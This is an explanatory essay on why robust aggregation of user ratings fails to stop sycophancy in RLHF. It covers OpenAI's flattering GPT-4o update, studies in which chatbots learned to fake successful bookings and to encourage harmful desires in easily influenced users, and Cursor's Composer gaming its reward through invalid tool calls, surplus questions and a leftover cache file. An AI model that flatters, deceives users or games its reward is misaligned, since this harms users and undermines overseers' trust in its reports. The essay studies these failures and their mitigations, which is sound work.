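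A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing ways of learning from several people's ratings are not strategyproof. One of its examples has two people and two possible replies. Ann cares only about brevity, and Ben cares only about warmth.

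| Reply | Brevity | Warmth | Value to Ann | Value to Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.375 |

If Ann and Ben both rate replies honestly, the model learns to give reply A. But Ann can rate replies as if she disliked warmth as much as she likes brevity. Reply A then appears to be worth 0 to her, which lowers its average to 0.25, so the model learns to give reply B. Ann gains 0.25 and Ben loses 0.5.

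Clipping reduces the effect of such exaggeration but doesn't remove the incentive for it. Ann's true preferences have length 1 and her false ones about 1.41. After the provider scales the false ones down to 1, the averages are 0.25 for A and 0.265 for B, so she still narrowly gets the result she wants.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case one dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. They also prove that with k raters, any strictly strategyproof method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best achievable average satisfaction, however much data it has. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result about elections, which implies that a voting rule nobody can manipulate must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two candidates. With 10,000 accounts, the guarantee would be a ten-thousandth of the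 best achievable average satisfaction. Typical cases may be much better, but no provider would adopt a rule on that basis.

Their alternative is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates each person's preferences from their ratings, with a margin of error, and takes the median for each feature, such as brevity or warmth. It then chooses the model that does best under the least favourable medians within those margins. If each person gives n ratings and there are d features, the most anyone can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n). When everyone is honest, the loss compared with the best model is at most of the order of

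√(d/k) + k · √(d/n)

The √(d/k) part comes from using a median instead of an average, and it shrinks as more people take part. The other part comes from errors in estimating each person's preferences, and it grows with the number of people. With 10 features and 1,000 people, the first part is 0.1, but the second falls below 1 only when each person gives more than 10 million ratings. With 100 people, that threshold is 100,000 ratings each. These figures leave out constants, but they suggest the method might suit a small panel of paid annotators rather than the public. The second part's factor of k remains even if everyone has the same preferences.

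The proofs also assume that the provider chooses which examples each person rates, whereas chatbot users write their own prompts. The proofs further assume that each account belongs to a different person. If Ann opened enough accounts to outnumber Ben's, she could set the median without misreporting her taste.

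## When the majority's feedback is itself misleading

If most honest users shared Ann's taste, the median would follow it without any fake accounts.

Robust aggregation aims to recover the update that honest participants would have produced together. For a phone keyboard, that is close to what the provider wants, because the next word a person types is the right answer. A thumbs-up shows only that somebody liked a reply. People can honestly like a reply that misleads them, and because the model writes the replies they judge, training can raise approval without making the replies better.

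Suppose 1,000 honest users each describe a weak business plan, and the chatbot shows each of them a flattering reply and a candid one. If 600 prefer the flattering reply and 400 prefer the candid one, 600 accounts send +1 for the relevant parameter and 400 send −1.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Plain average | +0.2 |
| Norm clipping, limit of 1 | +0.2 |
| Multi-Krum, set to tolerate 100 hostile accounts | +0.33 |
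| Median | +1 |
| FLAME's filter, then the average | +1 |

Clipping changes nothing, because every update has the same length. The last three rules discard or ignore some or all of the 400 and move the model further towards flattery than plain averaging does. Training eleven reward models on random groups of accounts would not help either, because about 60% of each group would like the flattery and all eleven models would probably favour it.

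### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people, encouraged impulsive decisions and reinforced anger and doubt. OpenAI gives its explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains on several reward signals at once, which cover whether a reply is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's written rules, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

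As an invented example, suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply 0.30 above a flattering one, and each of three changes favours the flattering reply by 0.12. The candid reply leads by 0.18 with one change and by 0.06 with two. With all three, the flattering reply leads by 0.06, although the candid reply would have won in a test of any single change.

Before the release, OpenAI's fixed tests generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and trusted the users' reactions over the testers' impressions.

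For the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four said that users in an A/B test preferred the new version's replies and were more likely to come back daily. The teams that investigated afterwards concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI itself has said only that user feedback probably amplified the problem.

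Neither account mentions hostile users or an unusual group of users. The push towards sycophancy came from ordinary people who rated replies they liked. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. A clipping limit, a median or a screen would have had no outliers to suppress.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours. Sam Altman, the chief executive, acknowledged at the time that the restored version, from late March, was also too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

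### Why honest ratings favour agreement

Flattery appeals to people even when it harms them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants whose chatbot took their side rated its replies 9% higher than the others did, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They were also 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. These effects barely changed when Cheng and colleagues accounted for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI, so a provider could not avoid them by excluding a small group of vulnerable users.

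Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what preference tuning does with such a taste. They assume unlimited ratings and a reward model that learns from them perfectly. In the simplest case, every reply that agrees with a user's false belief earns one reward and every reply that corrects it earns another. Training then multiplies the odds that the model agrees by

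e^(β · (reward for agreeing − reward for correcting))

where β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose the model agrees 30% of the time at first, and raters prefer agreement in 60% of comparisons. By the formula that Meta's helpfulness model uses, that preference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.41. Agreement rises to 39% with β = 1 and to 76% with β = 5. Collecting more honest ratings would only measure the 60% more precisely.

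Shapira and colleagues used publicly available reward models to score replies to prompts in which a user suggested a wrong answer. For each prompt, they compared 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The replies that agreed had the higher average reward on 30% to 40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies then made the model agree more often on those prompts and less often on the others. So learning from preferences produces flattery on a large minority of questions.

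Shapira and colleagues also suspect that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt rates the replies, because someone who holds a false belief will tend to mark down a correction of it. They did not test this, but in a deployed chatbot the person who rates a reply is nearly always the one who wrote the prompt.

### Users who are easier to please

The harm can also fall on a few users while everyone else gets good replies. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model on likes and dislikes from simulated users, whose part another language model played. They built four kinds of conversation:

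- In therapy conversations, users wanted support for a harmful desire, such as taking drugs. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed but the user could not see this. The chatbot learned to report a successful booking or to talk the user out of the trip.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks.
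- In political conversations, it learned to agree strongly with extreme opinions.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. In the advice conversations, the chatbot influenced its own feedback by changing what users did. Users who took the harmful step it advised had a good experience in the short term and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly.

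At first every simulated user rewarded harmful replies, which is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users easy to influence and gave the model background information that hinted at each user's character. The model learned to encourage the harmful desires of the 2% and to give the other 98% appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, although here the trigger is the user's character and nobody inserted it deliberately.

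The 2% would keep their influence under clipping, and a median that blocked the change would also discard everything else these users wanted, as with the Icelandic speakers.

Often the model cannot tell who is easy to please. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied this case with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and simulated users who brought it emotional problems. The researchers varied only the share of users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then showed the model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether the writer was at fault.

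Before this training, the model told 34% of the at-fault writers that they were not in the wrong. That share stayed the same when no users sought validation, and rose by 3 to 4 points for each extra ten percentage points of users who did. The model also approved of blameless writers more often, so it had lowered its standard for everyone. Approval rose almost as much among at-fault writers who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong (11 points) as among those who did not (13 points).

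In another version, the model could see the simulated users' goals during training. It then approved of validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and approved of at-fault writers with other goals less often than before. This fits what Williams and colleagues found. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations can learn a lot about its users, and OpenAI reported that memory sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse.

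If only a quarter of users want validation, a median over accounts might keep the model's standard where it was. In the business-plan example, the median moved the standard instead. The median follows the majority on each question, and the provider does not know beforehand which side that will be.

Both studies used simulated users and small models, so the effect sizes may not carry over to real users or larger models. Zhang and colleagues also compared six published models that developers had trained for empathy with the models they started from. When writers were at fault and had asked for honesty, five of the six told them more often than the original models did that they were not in the wrong. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because each model also differed from its original in other ways.

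### Cursor's two cases

Jackson and colleagues describe two cases at Cursor in which the problem was how the company scored users' behaviour, not what users liked.

Cursor originally threw away any training example in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, since those examples never earned a negative reward. Training made its other failed responses less likely, and because probabilities add up to 1, invalid calls became more likely. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

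In the other case, part of the reward came from Composer's edits, and there was no penalty for code it did not write. It began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Such questions are sometimes appropriate, but the reward did not penalise asking too many, so the share of responses with edits kept falling. Cursor noticed the fall through its monitoring and changed the reward.

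The same scoring rules applied to every account, so the error was in everybody's updates. A robust rule would have passed it on.

Jackson and colleagues accept that a model has more to exploit in real use than in simulation, because it can game any step between the user's action and the reward. But they argue that such gaming is harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulated task simply scores higher, whereas real users have work to finish and are less forgiving, so each attempt serves as a kind of bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must improve the model.

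That last step assumes that the reward captures what users want, which it did not in either of Cursor's cases. Cursor discovered the excess of questions by monitoring a metric outside the reward, not through complaints. Cheating can also be detected in simulated tasks. While training a later version, Composer 2.5, to rebuild deleted features, Cursor found that the model had recovered a deleted function's definition from a leftover cache file. It diagnosed this with automated monitoring agents, without any users.

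The argument is stronger where people soon learn whether an answer was good. Programmers find out when code fails, and Cursor measures whether edits stay in their projects. ChatGPT's users also exposed the flattery within days, but through public complaints, after the A/B testers' reactions had favoured the update. Users cannot report problems they cannot see, such as the failed bookings in Williams and colleagues' simulation or a security hole in code that runs correctly. Cursor expects its agents to work for hours before anyone looks at the result. Users would then give clearer feedback, because they would judge finished work, but they would see fewer of the steps.

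### Standards from outside the feedback

The provider therefore needs some standard that users' approval cannot change. FLTrust's trusted dataset serves as that standard in federated learning. A chatbot provider can also use written rules, separate training objectives and fixed tests of behaviour.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its published guide to how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the flattering update, so written rules are not enough without enforcement. Williams and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. They gave it a general instruction, a list of principles or a five-point scale of harm, and in one version they used the removed conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. The chatbot could still learn harmful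 behaviour from borderline conversations that passed the filter. In the booking task, it stopped reporting bookings it had not made and instead discouraged people from booking, which is harder to detect.

Meta encountered a related problem with real users. People rarely attach a heart to a refusal, so the heart-predicting model sometimes penalised justified refusals. Han and colleagues tried to remove such examples with a small safety classifier, but this helped only marginally.

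Trusted data did little in Williams and colleagues' tests. They mixed standard safety examples into every round, but the therapy chatbot stayed harmful even when these made up 75% of the training data. It scored better on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, though, which could give a provider false confidence. Stored safety examples worked much better in Alssum and colleagues' experiments, but those used a fixed dataset, whereas in Williams and colleagues' tests each new version of the model produced fresh conversations for users to reward.

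A separate objective can oppose the users' preference directly. Shapira and colleagues show that the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs is a penalty on replies that agree with them. In the example where agreement rose from 30% to 76%, a penalty equal to the reward gap of 0.41 would hold it at 30%. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with this penalty, and the provider must be able to recognise both the false belief and the agreement. Zhang and colleagues tried other penalties but do not recommend them because the results varied so much between training runs.

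OpenAI's next main model, GPT-5, offers the best evidence that such an objective can work at scale. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the standard version of GPT-5. In early tests on live traffic, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. If OpenAI used similar graders for training and testing, though, part of the gain may come from the model learning to score well with the grader.

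Experts can also set the standard. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental-health specialists on how ChatGPT should respond to people in distress, and says this led to 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of its standards.

An outside objective still has to carry enough weight. Meta's chatbot was trained on a safety reward as well as the hearts, but its safety score fell with both the smaller and the larger weight on hearts. A provider could cap the combined weight of all user signals, in addition to the cap on each account. In the example with three changes, a cap below 0.30 on their total effect would have kept the candid reply ahead.

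Fixed tests can show whether the weight is enough if they measure the right behaviour. Meta's heart-predicting model does not, because it predicts approval. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users, so it would probably have given a high score to an update like OpenAI's. Han and colleagues themselves say that a provider should use it only together with tests of helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

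General tests of sycophancy can miss the problem too. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the Qwen models' scores on an established sycophancy test stayed within about 4 points of the original model's, while their approval of at-fault writers rose by 6 to 25 points. A set of cases with known verdicts, some of which included a request for honesty, revealed the change. To catch a model that singles out certain people, a provider would also have to include descriptions of those people in its test prompts, and so would need some idea of who they are.

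OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. But it still faces pressure to increase use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year.
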